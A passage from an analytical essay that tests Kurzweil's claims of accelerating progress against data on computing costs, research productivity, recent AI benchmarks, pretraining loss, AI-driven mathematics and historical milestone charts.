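The economist William Nordhaus built an independent series for *The Progress of Computing* (2001), using the cost of doing standard calculations by hand, by mechanical calculator and by computer. He found that performance per constant dollar improved perhaps tenfold in the century before the Second World War, and that it grew by an average of 55 percent a year from 1940 to 2001, doubling every nineteen months. Kurzweil estimates that it doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, a gain of about ten-thousandfold.

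Kurzweil and Nordhaus both find faster growth at the end of the twentieth century than at its start. In Nordhaus's series, though, most of the increase comes in one jump, when electronics replaced gears and relays. Kurzweil's date of 2045 depends on the growth rate continuing to rise until then, and a single jump gives no reason to expect that.

*Trends in GPU Price-Performance* (2022), a study by Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu for the research group Epoch AI, provides a narrower check for recent decades. It uses data on 470 graphics processors, the chips on which most AI runs, released between 2006 and 2021. Operations per second per dollar doubled about every two and a half years. At that rate, the gain over eighteen years would be about 160-fold, one seventieth of Kurzweil's.

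Some of this gap probably comes from what counts as a computation. Kurzweil takes the best machine of any type, so his line can pass from general-purpose processors to chips built for AI, which perform far more operations by using shorter, less precise numbers. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu compare one class of chip doing one kind of arithmetic. Neither choice is wrong, but a seventyfold disagreement about the best-measured quantity on Kurzweil's list is a reason to be cautious about the others.

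Epoch AI's latest figures show faster growth, partly because they measure different things. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the AI computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. That growth reflects both how much companies spend and how much computing capacity each dollar buys. They add that the speed at which chips run finished AI models can improve much more than their raw arithmetic speed. Stewart (2026), in the October issue of *The Epoch Brief*, reports that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than prices fell for any other transformative technology. Better software and cheaper chips both contribute to that fall, and for customers who care only about the answers they get, this price is more useful than a measure of raw computation.

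What do people get for all this computing? Neil Thompson, Shuning Ge and Gabriel Manso tried to find out in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (2022). They traced performance over time in chess, Go, weather prediction, protein folding and oil exploration, and compared it with the computing power that each field used. Computing accounted for between 49 and 94 percent of the improvement. But it took exponential growth in computing to produce roughly linear gains in performance, so that

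performance ≈ a + b × log(computing power).

If computing power doubles at regular intervals, performance on this formula rises by the same amount each time. Chess is weak evidence of diminishing returns because its ratings are already logarithmic, as Felten's example showed. Weather forecasting is stronger evidence because errors in tomorrow's temperature are measured in degrees, which a farmer can use directly. The weather evidence suggests that Kurzweil's best series can be perfectly exponential while the things people buy computers for improve linearly.

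### Research effort and counts of inventions

Economists have found a similar pattern one step earlier, in the research that produces better technology. Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb start *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) from an accounting identity:

growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers.

If a technology improves at a steady rate while the number of researchers grows, each researcher must be contributing less. The best-known case in "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" is the computer chip. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years from 1971 to 2014, but research productivity fell by a factor of 18 over the same period, and the industry made up the difference with more people and money. For the American economy as a whole, the paper estimates that research productivity has fallen by a factor of 41 since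 the 1930s, while research effort has risen by a factor of 23.

Thorstad gives two more cases. In the 1950s, American regulators approved over forty drugs for every billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research spending, but in the 2000s they approved less than one. Between 1971 and 1991, developed countries raised their spending on agricultural research by more than 60 percent, while the growth of crop yields per acre dropped by 15 percent.

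The drug figures contrast with one of Kurzweil's favorite curves, the cost of sequencing a human genome. He reports that this cost has fallen by about 99.997 percent, or more than thirty-thousand-fold. Sequencing was already getting much cheaper in the 2000s, when a billion dollars of drug research produced less than ever. But drugs take many years to develop, so any benefit from cheap sequencing would show up only in later figures.

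Chip density grew at about the same rate throughout, so none of this shows that the output curve is bending down. Kurzweil also allowed for growing effort, since his 2001 model has spending on computers rise exponentially. Progress was a steady exponential if measured in transistors per chip, but it slowed for forty years if measured as improvement per researcher. These series end too early to show whether machines can now do the work of the extra researchers.

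In *A possible declining trend for worldwide innovation* (2005), the physicist Jonathan Huebner argued that innovation had been slowing for more than a century. He took about 7,200 events from a published history of science and technology and divided the number in each period by the world's population. This rate peaked in 1873 and had fallen since. His other measure, American patents per person, peaked in 1915.

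Kurzweil replied in New Scientist that the list was arbitrary and had no basis as a measure of innovation. The futurist John Smart argued that innovation increasingly happens inside machines and complex systems, where an author compiling notable inventions wouldn't see it. Both have a point. Historians also need hindsight to recognize important inventions, so the list undercounts recent ones.

Dividing by population also produces much of the decline. The world had nearly five times as many people in 2005 as in 1873, so a constant number of inventions a year would appear as a fall of almost 80 percent in inventions per person. Dividing by population makes sense for measuring how inventive people are, but much less sense for Kurzweil's question, because a person living through technological change has to cope with all the inventions, however many inventors there were. Kurzweil's complaint about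 arbitrary lists is awkward for him to make, though, because the paradigm-shift rate is based partly on lists of the same kind.

### The newest measures of AI

AI now has its own progress curves, and several of them have turned upward. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks (fixed sets of test problems) into one scale. Indexes like this give each model an ability θ and each question a difficulty b, and set the chance of a correct answer at

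P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))),

where a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. Like chess ratings, the scale is logarithmic, so a straight line on it already means exponential growth in the odds of success.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) tested four measures for acceleration. The researchers fitted eight kinds of curve, from a straight line to a hyperbola, to the early part of each measure's record and scored each curve on how well it predicted the following six months. Three measures had sped up: the capabilities index, a similar index for mathematics, and the logarithm of the length of task that models can complete.

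Two straight lines predicted best, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as steeply. Several other accelerating curves did nearly as well, so the data don't determine the exact shape. But the two-line curve describes one change of pace in 2024, with steady progress before and after, so it gives no particular support to the idea that growth keeps getting faster.

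The fourth measure comes from WeirdML, a benchmark that gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. A single straight line fitted its results best. Epoch AI suggest that developers hadn't trained models for such conditions, and note that about a year of earlier data was too little to detect a break reliably. They also point out that the three accelerating measures consist mostly of programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. That makes those fields well suited to reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for success.

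The index has kept rising since. Bogaart and colleagues report a record score of 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, above what the earlier trend for reasoning models predicted. nostalgebraist (2024), in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread of short posts that continues into late 2026, looks at the companies separately. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025, which let Anthropic catch up and take the lead. Each company sped up once, so the two doublings don't combine into a fourfold speedup at the industry's leading edge. On this reading, Anthropic sped up because it began using large-scale reinforcement learning, about a year after OpenAI, and the change can be explained without AI systems speeding up AI research.

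#### How long a task AI can do

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures progress by a model's time horizon, which is how long a person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. METR's first analysis, in 2025, found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The growth rate has since risen to a doubling every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review.

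*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents the latest version, which adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Newsroom America reports that some abilities are still improving exponentially and that judgment lags behind coding. When METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, its staff found none of the results useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

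The doubling time is more robust than the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowing for uncertainty in how long people take on the tasks, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation. But a systematic error as large as the typical difference between one person and another would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and counting people's failed attempts would raise them by 28 to 47 percent. METR may have given the harder tasks to stronger people, which could still affect the trend.

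A deeper problem is that human time is an uneven measure of difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, compared the two across 228 tasks and 26 models and found that difficulty hardly rises with length between two and thirty minutes. A model can therefore go from three-minute tasks to thirty-minute tasks with a small gain in ability, but it needs a much larger gain to go from thirty minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold steps. Even if ability rose at a steady pace, the time horizon would rise quickly while models crossed the two-to-thirty-minute range and more slowly afterward.

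A horizon on benchmark tasks also does not carry over directly to a workplace. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons estimated from benchmark scores with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own work. For tasks that a model completes 80 percent of the time, the estimates were 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times longer than Google's. Naam also finds that OpenAI's horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolation from benchmarks implied.

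This is good evidence that benchmarks exaggerate how capable AI is at real work, but weaker evidence about how fast it is improving. In the same November release, OpenAI estimated that its agents finished 46 percent of the two-to-four-hour research tasks that staff gave them in October, up from 23 percent in March. That rate doubled in seven months, but it can't double twice more because a percentage stops at 100, so following the trend will require longer tasks.

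#### How well a model predicts text

In November 2026 OpenAI released a series that avoids test questions altogether. Before any other training, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge body of text. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the scoring with the sentence "I really like chocolate". One gives the model the first three words and looks up the probability p that it assigned to the fourth. Averaged over n tokens, the score is

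loss = −(1/n) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ).

A lower loss means better prediction. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argues for loss as a common measure across AI companies because most AI techniques only harness the intelligence that comes from learning to predict. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss.

Cotra and Denain (2026) analyzed the figures for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The figures cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same withheld sample of OpenAI's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026, and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. This means the typical probability that a model gave to the correct next token used to rise by about 2 percent a year, and now rises by about 17 percent.

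METR found this surprising because the usual scaling laws predict a slowdown. They describe loss as

L = L₀ + A × C^(−α),

where C is the computing used in training, L₀ is a floor that no model can get below, and A and α are constants. If C grows exponentially, the distance to the floor shrinks by the same percentage every year. The yearly fall in loss should therefore get smaller as time goes on, and a sevenfold increase means that something else changed, such as the training methods or the pace at which OpenAI scaled up.

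gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, thinks the public record explains most of it. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, described the model released around the time of the break as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had nearly the same loss although almost three years separated them. A curve that has stood still and then catches up will show a high ratio of new speed to old, even if its average over the whole period is unremarkable.

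Mowshowitz also reports the philosopher Toby Ord's worry that the curve's shape is an artifact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts it, but says that OpenAI admits the withheld sample is small, and that the company changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Anthropic's loss curve, which Kaplan (2026) published in December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, offers a partial check. METR judged that Anthropic's loss had also fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). Techkoll also gives a range of four to ten times for OpenAI's speedup, depending on how one fits the trend.

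So the speedup in prediction is probably real, at least at OpenAI, but it came at a different time from the speedup in ability. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3, which had about equal losses but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of that gain came from reinforcement learning, and Kaplan stresses that pretraining loss does not reflect reinforcement learning's contribution. Then in 2026 the loss fell sharply, but neither Epoch AI's index nor METR's own showed a matching break, according to Techkoll's account of a METR research note. The note suggests that models also differ in how well they use a longer answer, which can raise their scores with little change in loss.

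The date at which AI progress accelerated depends on how it is measured. Test scores for one company's models show an acceleration in 2024, while loss for the same company's models over the same few years shows a standstill in 2024 and an acceleration in 2026. The data on these models are far better than any on the progress of a civilization.

#### Open problems in mathematics

The sharpest turn is in mathematics, measured by the number of open problems solved. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranks open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 were solved within six months, more than in all the years from 1992 to 2025 combined. The previous record for a full year was four. One of the 32 was the Riemann hypothesis, which Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved in November using the company's internal Claude models.

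In six months of 2026, people and AI systems resolved 95 of the top 300 problems. AI systems, alone or with human partners, resolved 88 of them, and people working alone resolved seven. Techno | Phil | oSoph's *Mathematical Proofs by AI* (2026), which quotes these counts, equates those six months with 25 years of ordinary progress, or fifty times the usual rate.

A count of famous problems is flawed as a long-run measure. Only 68 of the top 100 remain unsolved, and at the recent pace they would run out in about a year. The curve would then go flat even if mathematics was doing well. The count also leaves out new theories that nobody had thought to ask for. But a proved theorem stays proved, and the problems were chosen by mathematicians who wanted the answers, often long before AI existed, rather than by companies writing a benchmark for their models.

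Here the curve for one field, mathematics, has become close to vertical in any reasonable unit. The change even resembles Kurzweil's test of progress too fast for unenhanced people to follow. Techno | Phil | oSoph describes reviewers who can't keep up with the flood of proofs, and gives the length of the Riemann proof as several tens of thousands of pages. Mathematics is also about the most favorable field possible. A proof needs no factory, clinical trial or customer, and a computer can often check it, so better reasoning leads almost directly to finished results.

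### From one steep curve to the whole economy

Total output is the only quantity on Kurzweil's list that covers nearly everything people make and do for pay. Rapid progress in one activity raises total output roughly in proportion to that activity's share of spending. If an activity that takes 1 percent of spending becomes 10 percent more productive in a year, total output rises by about a tenth of a percent. Pure mathematics takes far less than 1 percent, so even a fiftyfold speedup there would barely raise total output until other people put the theorems to use.

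The share itself can change, and Nordhaus made this the center of *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021). Imagine that the economy uses information, which keeps getting cheaper, and everything else, which doesn't. In the standard model the two kinds of spending stand in the ratio

spending on information / spending on the rest = k × (price of information / price of the rest)^(1 − σ),

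where k is a constant and σ (the elasticity of substitution) describes how easily one can replace the other. If σ is 2, halving the price of information doubles the ratio. Information takes over more and more of the economy, and its rapid growth becomes everyone's growth. If σ is 0.5, halving the price shrinks the ratio by almost a third. The economy then fills up with whatever is still expensive, and the fastest-improving sector matters less each year.

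Nordhaus looked in American data for signs of an approaching singularity, such as rising productivity growth and a shift in spending toward the goods whose prices fall fastest. Most of his tests came out negative, and he concluded that the singularity was not near. Some trends, such as the growing share of income that goes to the owners of capital, were moving in the predicted direction, but so slowly that the economy would need roughly a century to reach the threshold.

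Those data end before today's AI systems. Such systems could raise σ a great deal by doing work that only people could do until now, so the tests can't rule out a takeover that begins with AI.

Kurzweil has long responded to weak productivity figures by arguing that economic statistics miss much of the benefit of information technology, because they undercount improvements in quality and barely count what people get for free. His argument is good, and Nordhaus himself provided some of the best evidence for it in the 1990s, when he showed that official price indexes had missed most of the fall in the cost of light since the early nineteenth century.

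But an undercount can hide a high growth rate more easily than a rising one. If the statistics miss two percentage points of growth every year, true growth is two points higher than the official rate both now and in the past. For official growth to stay near 2 percent while true growth climbed to 10, the error would have to grow from zero to eight points.

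## The charts of milestones in evolution and technology

Kurzweil holds that progress has been accelerating since life began. Economic statistics don't go back nearly that far, so for the full history he uses lists of important events and measures the pace of change by the time between one event and the next.

### How the Countdown chart works

The best-known chart is "Countdown to Singularity", in the 2005 chapter from The Kurzweil Library. Each point is an event. The horizontal axis shows how many years ago it happened, and the vertical axis shows how many years passed before the next event. Both scales are logarithmic. The origin of life is at the top left, two billion years before the next event, the first complex cells. The personal computer is at the bottom right, fourteen years before the World Wide Web. About twenty events, including the first reptiles, spoken language, agriculture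 and the Industrial Revolution, lie close to a straight line between those two points.

The Web doesn't have its own point on the chart because Kurzweil couldn't yet know how long it would be until the next event. He published the chart in 2005, so its last point is about thirty years before publication.

Kurzweil writes that order and complexity are growing exponentially in these charts, but the charts plot only the gaps between events that somebody thought important. Those gaps measure the pace of change only if the events matter about equally, so that the Cambrian explosion, when most animal body plans appeared, counts for as much as the personal computer. The choice of biological events also makes the charts more likely to show acceleration. Kurzweil goes from primates to the ape superfamily, the human family, the genus *Homo* and our species, a series of ever smaller groups that all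 contain us. A zoologist could subdivide the ancestry of horses in the same way and find events getting closer together toward the modern horse.

### Fifteen lists, mostly from one article

Kurzweil expects to be accused of picking events to fit a trend. He replies that the trend doesn't depend on his selection, and plots fifteen lists of milestones together, including ones from the astronomer Carl Sagan, the Encyclopaedia Britannica, the American Museum of Natural History and the Nobel laureate Paul Boyer. The points scatter more widely than those in his own chart, but the trend is the same.

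Fourteen of the fifteen lists are in the appendices of one article, Theodore Modis's *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* (2002). Modis, a physicist who works as a forecaster, collected twelve from other people, added one of his own, and printed another that a reviewer had pointed out to him. The fifteenth, which Kurzweil labels "Modis 2003", is an average of the first thirteen. Modis also assigned the exact dates for Sagan's, Boyer's and the museum's events. He says that the other twelve lists influenced his own to some extent, and that he wrote it partly because all of them except Sagan's neglected the twentieth century.

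Eight of the fifteen lists contain no event later than the earliest writing, about 5,000 years ago, except that two include an entry for the present day. These eight may offer some evidence about the pace of biological evolution, but none about the steam engine or the computer.

Sagan's list has a different problem, which is that much of its acceleration comes from his switch to smaller units of time. He compressed the history of the universe into one calendar year, in which a day represents about 41 million years and a second about 475 years. His fifteen entries between the first worms and the first hominids are roughly 40 million years apart, and his ten between the first Egyptian dynasties and the Renaissance are roughly 500 years apart. The gaps hardly shrink within either stretch. Modis noticed that Sagan seemed to be reporting what happened in each slot of the calendar.

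To combine the lists, Modis sorted all 302 dates into time buckets that get logarithmically wider toward the past. He chose the buckets so that each would contain one cluster of dates, and took the peak of each cluster as a "canonical milestone", 28 in all. This comes close to assuming the result. If every bucket reaches twice as far back as the one after it, and every bucket yields one milestone, then each milestone will be roughly twice as old as the next, whatever the events are. Modis says he chose these buckets after plotting the dates on several ordinary scales, so he had some reason for them. But he used logarithmic buckets to make the milestones, so nobody can treat their logarithmic spacing as a discovery.

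Modis complained that Kurzweil had used his data without checking its quality or estimating the errors, and had added an average of thirteen lists to the same thirteen lists to make the evidence look broader. Modis is right about the double counting, although Kurzweil did print "thirteen lists" under his chart of the canonical milestones. Modis later argued against the Singularity itself in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, saying that exponential growth in nature turns into S-curves.

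Kurzweil's defense does show that the line isn't a product of his personal taste. It doesn't show that fifteen people found it independently.

### What a straight line means on these axes

Let a be an event's age and g the gap between it and the next event. A straight line with a slope of one on two logarithmic scales means that log g = log a + log c, or

g = c × a.

Every gap is then the same share, c, of the event's age. Modis's milestones fit this well, with c at about one half.

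| Milestone | Years before 2000 | Years to the next milestone | Gap as a share of age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life on Earth | 4 billion | 2 billion | 0.50 |
| Cambrian explosion | 430 million | 220 million | 0.51 |
| Humans and chimpanzees diverge | 5.1 million | 2.9 million | 0.57 |
| Modern humans | 105,700 | 69,900 | 0.66 |
| Agriculture | 11,000 | 6,093 | 0.55 |
| Renaissance, printing press | 539 | 314 | 0.58 |
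| Modern physics, electricity | 100 | 50 | 0.50 |
| DNA, transistor, nuclear energy | 50 | 45 | 0.90 |

Suppose that c is exactly one half and that an event happened 1,000 years before the chart's zero date. The next event comes 500 years before that date, then 250, then 125. Ten events after the first, only about a year is left, and infinitely many more events have to fit into it. The number of events per year is 1/(c × a), so it grows hyperbolically.

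Exponential acceleration looks different. If the gap halves every H years, then an event of age a has a gap of

g = g₀ × 2^(a/H),

where g₀ is the gap at the zero date. Here log g rises in proportion to a itself rather than to log a. On the axes of the Countdown chart this gives a curve that is almost level for recent events and gets steeper and steeper for older ones. It becomes a straight line only if the time axis is an ordinary one.

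On the next page, Kurzweil plots the same events with an ordinary time axis. The points sink slowly for billions of years and then plunge at the edge of the chart, which he remarks "shows the acceleration more dramatically". Because the points do not form a straight line, the chart also shows that the acceleration isn't exponential.

Kurzweil's claim that the rate of paradigm shifts doubles every decade can't hold for long on this chart either. On Modis's list, the gap between major events was 50 years in 1900. If the gap was ten years in 2000 and the rate had doubled every decade for a century, the gap in 1900 would have been more than 10,000 years, nearly the whole time since people invented agriculture.

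### How memory could draw the same line

In *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History*, the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber presents a list of milestones like Kurzweil's. It begins with modern humans spreading from Africa some 40,000 years ago, and the intervals between milestones halve each time, converging around 2040. Schmidhuber cautions that he may be biased, since he was born in 1963 and would very much like to see it happen. He also suggests that the pattern may come from how people remember the past, if they give the same amount of memory to each period even though it is twice as long as the next.

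A preference for recent events would be enough to produce a straight line on Kurzweil's chart, even without any acceleration. Suppose that one notable event has happened every year since the beginning of time, and that a list-maker includes an event that is a years old with probability 2/a, which is one in five for an event ten years ago and one in five hundred for an event a thousand years ago. Near age a, the list then has an average of 2/a entries per year of history, so the average gap is a/2. On Kurzweil's axes, the entries scatter around a straight line with a slope of one, and c is one half, about the same as for Modis's milestones.

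Schmidhuber imagines a historian in 1525 making the same mistake. Printing had reached the West around 1444, Columbus crossed the Atlantic 48 years later, and the Reformation came about 24 years after that. If the intervals kept halving, they would shrink to zero around 1540.

Kelly similarly argues in The Technium that anyone who drew the Countdown chart in 1800 would have found the Singularity arriving in 1800. This is true if people in 1800 also remembered recent events in more detail, but not if the data follow a real hyperbola, which reaches zero on the same date whenever the chart is drawn. On Modis's list, the last gap that was complete by 1800 is the 314 years from the Renaissance to the Industrial Revolution, which doesn't suggest that convergence was imminent. One could test the two explanations by collecting lists from earlier centuries and checking whether the date of convergence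 depends on when the author lived. As Schmidhuber points out, Kurzweil's historians are all contemporary, so his lists can't settle the question.

Modis (2025), in *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, partly answers the same doubt, which he had raised himself in 2012. Someone had told him that Facebook belonged on his list, and he asked whether Thomas Edison would have thought so, or whether anyone would have heard of it in a thousand years. He now argues that people don't forget the greatest milestones, and that his forecasts depend mostly on the six latest, starting with the Renaissance. He thinks that period is too short for any milestone of that rank to have been forgotten.

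His answer seems right about forgetting. But a list-maker can also overrate recent developments, as Modis's Facebook example shows, which makes the last gaps on the list too short even if nobody has forgotten anything. The answer also gives up most of the chart, since the billions of years before the Renaissance no longer count for much as evidence.

### Drum's extension and Kurzweil's reply

Kevin Drum, a blogger for the magazine Washington Monthly, noticed the convergence when he extended the Countdown chart from the personal computer, where it stops, to the present. In *the singularity* (2005), he wrote that the Singularity ought to be "right on our doorstep" rather than forty years away, and asked what had gone wrong.

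Kurzweil answered by email that it isn't valid to extend a chart with two logarithmic scales. He said a straight line can be extended only if the time axis is linear, and after checking that the technology won't run into a limit. When Kelly brought up Drum's chart the following year, Kurzweil called the extension "utterly invalid". He wrote that the only point of these graphs is that "there has been acceleration".

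The line on Kurzweil's milestone charts can't be extended to the present. A logarithmic time axis never reaches zero, so the extended line would go on forever and imply that infinitely many milestones had occurred before someone drew the chart, which is false.

Kurzweil's general rule against extending a line on two logarithmic scales is too strict, though. Such a line can be extended as legitimately as any other if the time axis counts the years remaining until a fixed future date. But the line then leads to a literal mathematical singularity on that date, which Kurzweil has always said he doesn't mean. And if he keeps to his rule, he can't extend his milestones at all, because they don't form a straight line on an ordinary time axis. His reply to Drum therefore leaves the "Countdown to Singularity" as a record of the past that gives no date for the Singularity.

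### The fits by Korotayev and Panov

If the zero date doesn't have to be the present, one can ask which date fits best. Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, tried this with Modis's milestones, because he couldn't trace the data behind the Countdown chart itself. He divided one by each gap to get y, the number of milestones per year, and found the best fit to be

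y = 2.054 / (2029 − t),

where t is the calendar year. The formula accounts for 99.9 percent of the variation (R² = 0.999). Korotayev concludes that Kurzweil had drawn a hyperbola, called it exponential, and failed to notice that it resembled the curve of 1/x that he printed a few pages later to explain what a mathematical singularity is.

Korotayev had doubted such lists, and still has many complaints about how Modis and others choose and date their events. He began to take the lists seriously when one by the Russian physicist Alexander Panov gave almost the same result as Modis's. Panov had compiled his twenty "biospheric revolutions" without knowing of Modis's work, and the two lists had no source in common. Panov's list gives a zero date of 2027, which is also about when von Foerster's formula for world population reaches infinity.

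This answers the complaint that Kurzweil handled all of his lists himself. It doesn't answer Schmidhuber's objection, since Modis and Panov both wrote in the early 2000s and would share the same bias toward recent events. Korotayev finds that the two lists have little in common between 400 million and 150,000 years ago, where Modis has ten milestones and Panov seven. He is impressed that such different events follow the same formula. But if most of the events can change without affecting the curve, the curve may come from the way people space out a list. Even if history were perfectly steady, a list-maker with this bias would produce y = 2/a, which is almost exactly Korotayev's result.

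The date of 2029 is also much less certain than the fit suggests. Individual gaps typically differ from the formula by about 20 percent, and R² is so high only because the ages run from decades to ten billion years. Moving the zero date to 2000 or to 2045 changes R² by less than 0.001. Old events provide almost no information about the date, because a shift of sixteen years changes the age of agriculture by about 0.15 percent. Only the latest gaps matter, and they give different dates. Applying Korotayev's constant to each gap separately gives 2106 for the gap that began with the Renaissance, and 2032, 2003 and 2042 for the next three. Panov, using a different method on his own list, got 2004.

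The formula does roughly match Kurzweil's figure of a decade for the doubling time "right now". In 2005, 24 years before the hyperbola's zero date of 2029, the rate of milestones was on course to double in 12 years. In 1900, a doubling took about 65 years. But Kurzweil's estimate of 20,000 years of progress in this century depends on the doubling time staying at a decade until 2100, and on this curve it shrinks to zero by 2029.

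Korotayev doesn't expect anything to become infinite. World population has already stopped following its hyperbola, and he reads the date of 2029 in the same way, as a rough sign of when acceleration gives way to slowdown. He thinks the slowdown has been under way since the 1970s, based on population and on economic and scientific growth. His fit to the milestones can't show this slowdown, because its formula only allows acceleration.

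*Complexity growth patterns in the Big History* (Korotayev, 2024) has since reported slowing at the start of the record as well, with cosmic evolution decelerating for a few billion years after the Big Bang. Modis's own list shows no such slowdown, and it groups the Big Bang, quarks, protons and the first atoms into a single milestone.

### The milestones since 2000

In 2002 Modis fitted two curves to his milestones, and their forecasts are now old enough to test. In the curve he called exponential, each gap between milestones is a little under half as long as the last. This is exponential when counted by milestone but hyperbolic in calendar time, and the remaining gaps add up to less than 26 years. On this curve, all the change that could ever happen would have happened by about 2026, with milestones only five days apart near the end. Modis thought this absurd and preferred his other curve,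 an S-curve, which put the next milestone in 2038.

Twenty years later, Modis updated *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* and noted that the exponential curve had predicted milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018, but that nobody had seen any. Korotayev's formula has the same problem. Starting from the internet in 1995, it predicts milestones in about 2012, 2020, 2024 and 2026, each as important as the Industrial Revolution.

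Modis now counts one milestone since the internet, the arrival of AI, which he dates to 2023. The latest gap is therefore 28 years, after gaps of 50 and 45, so on his list milestones were still coming faster. AI arrived later than the hyperbola predicted and ten to fifteen years earlier than his S-curve forecasts did. Applying Korotayev's constant to this gap gives a zero date of about 2052. Someone who counted several breakthroughs within AI separately would get shorter gaps and an earlier date, while someone who thought AI less important than the printing press would add no new milestone.

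The evidence that progress has accelerated over the very long run doesn't depend on anyone's list of milestones. Archaeologists have found that stone hand axes kept much the same form for hundreds of thousands of years, and no modern technology has gone unchanged for a thousandth of that time. Kurzweil's charts illustrate this acceleration fairly, but they aren't evidence for exponential growth, because the points don't form the shape it would produce. Nor do they support a date of 2045 any more than 2003 or 2106. To say anything about the coming decades, he needs a reason why the gaps between milestones should keep shrinking.

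## The argument that progress will keep accelerating

Kurzweil expects the gaps between milestones to keep shrinking because of his law of accelerating returns, the thesis that each advance makes the next one easier. Other writers also expect progress to keep accelerating. In *Singularity Hypotheses*, a collection of essays by supporters and critics, Eden, Steinhart and colleagues (2012) summarize the general case in what they call the Argument from Acceleration. Its premises are that technological progress has been accelerating for a long time, that there are good reasons to think it will keep accelerating for at least several more decades, and that, if it does, it will radically transform people's bodies, minds, societies and economies. Its conclusion is that such a transformation is likely.

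The long record from hand axes to computers supports the claim that progress has accelerated, even though the world economy has grown at a fairly steady rate since 1950. Whether the outcome would count as a transformation depends on the threshold one chooses. Most of the dispute is about the decades between now and that outcome, because trends can stop, and a chart of a trend doesn't explain what keeps it going.

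### The law of accelerating returns

In his 2001 essay, Kurzweil argues that progress accelerates because people use the products of one stage of technology to make the next, and better tools speed up the work. In a piece for the website Edge, he recalled that engineers designed the first computers with pencil and paper and built them with screwdrivers and wire. Fifty years later, designers chose some high-level parameters and computers worked out twelve levels of intermediate design. He sees the same pattern in biology, where the Cambrian explosion settled the basic body plans of animals and evolution could then work faster on organs such as the brain.

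A technology attracts more money as it becomes more useful. In Kurzweil's growth model, growth is double exponential because spending rises exponentially. But spending can't outgrow the economy forever. If it starts at 2 percent of world output and grows by 10 percent a year while the economy grows by 3 percent, it takes up the whole economy in about sixty years. After that, the growth rate of computing could rise by only 3 percent a year instead of 10.

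Kurzweil accepts that any single technology follows an S-curve and levels off. He argues that a new technology then takes over, and he counts five in computing: electromechanical machines, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. In 2001 he expected integrated circuits to reach their limit by 2019, when their parts would be a few atoms wide, and he expected three-dimensional circuits to come next.

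Four handovers from one technology to the next are a short record for a law, and a successor isn't always ready. Around 1960, jet engines raised the speed of airliners by more than half. Apart from supersonic planes such as Concorde, which retired in 2003, airliners have flown no faster since. Kurzweil wrote that his law applies to all of technology, but airliners are a clear counterexample. His claim is easier to defend for information technology, where he says one can measure the effect most precisely.

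### How strong the feedback has to be

Suppose A is the level of technology on some scale, and that its slope depends on the level already reached:

dA/dt = c × A^p.

Here c sets the initial pace and p sets the strength of the feedback. The growth rate is c × A^(p − 1). If p is below 1, the growth rate falls as technology improves. If p is 1, the growth rate is constant and A grows exponentially. If p is above 1, the growth rate rises, and A reaches infinity at t = 1/((p − 1) × c) if it starts at 1. The table assumes that A starts at 1 and grows by 7 percent a year at first, which would double it in ten years if that rate held.

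| p | Growth rate once A has risen 1,000-fold | A after 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.2 percent | 20 |
| 0.9 | 3.5 percent | 200 |
| 1 | 7 percent | 1,100 |
| 1.1 | 14 percent | 170,000 (infinite in year 143) |
| 2 | 7,000 percent | none (infinite in year 14) |

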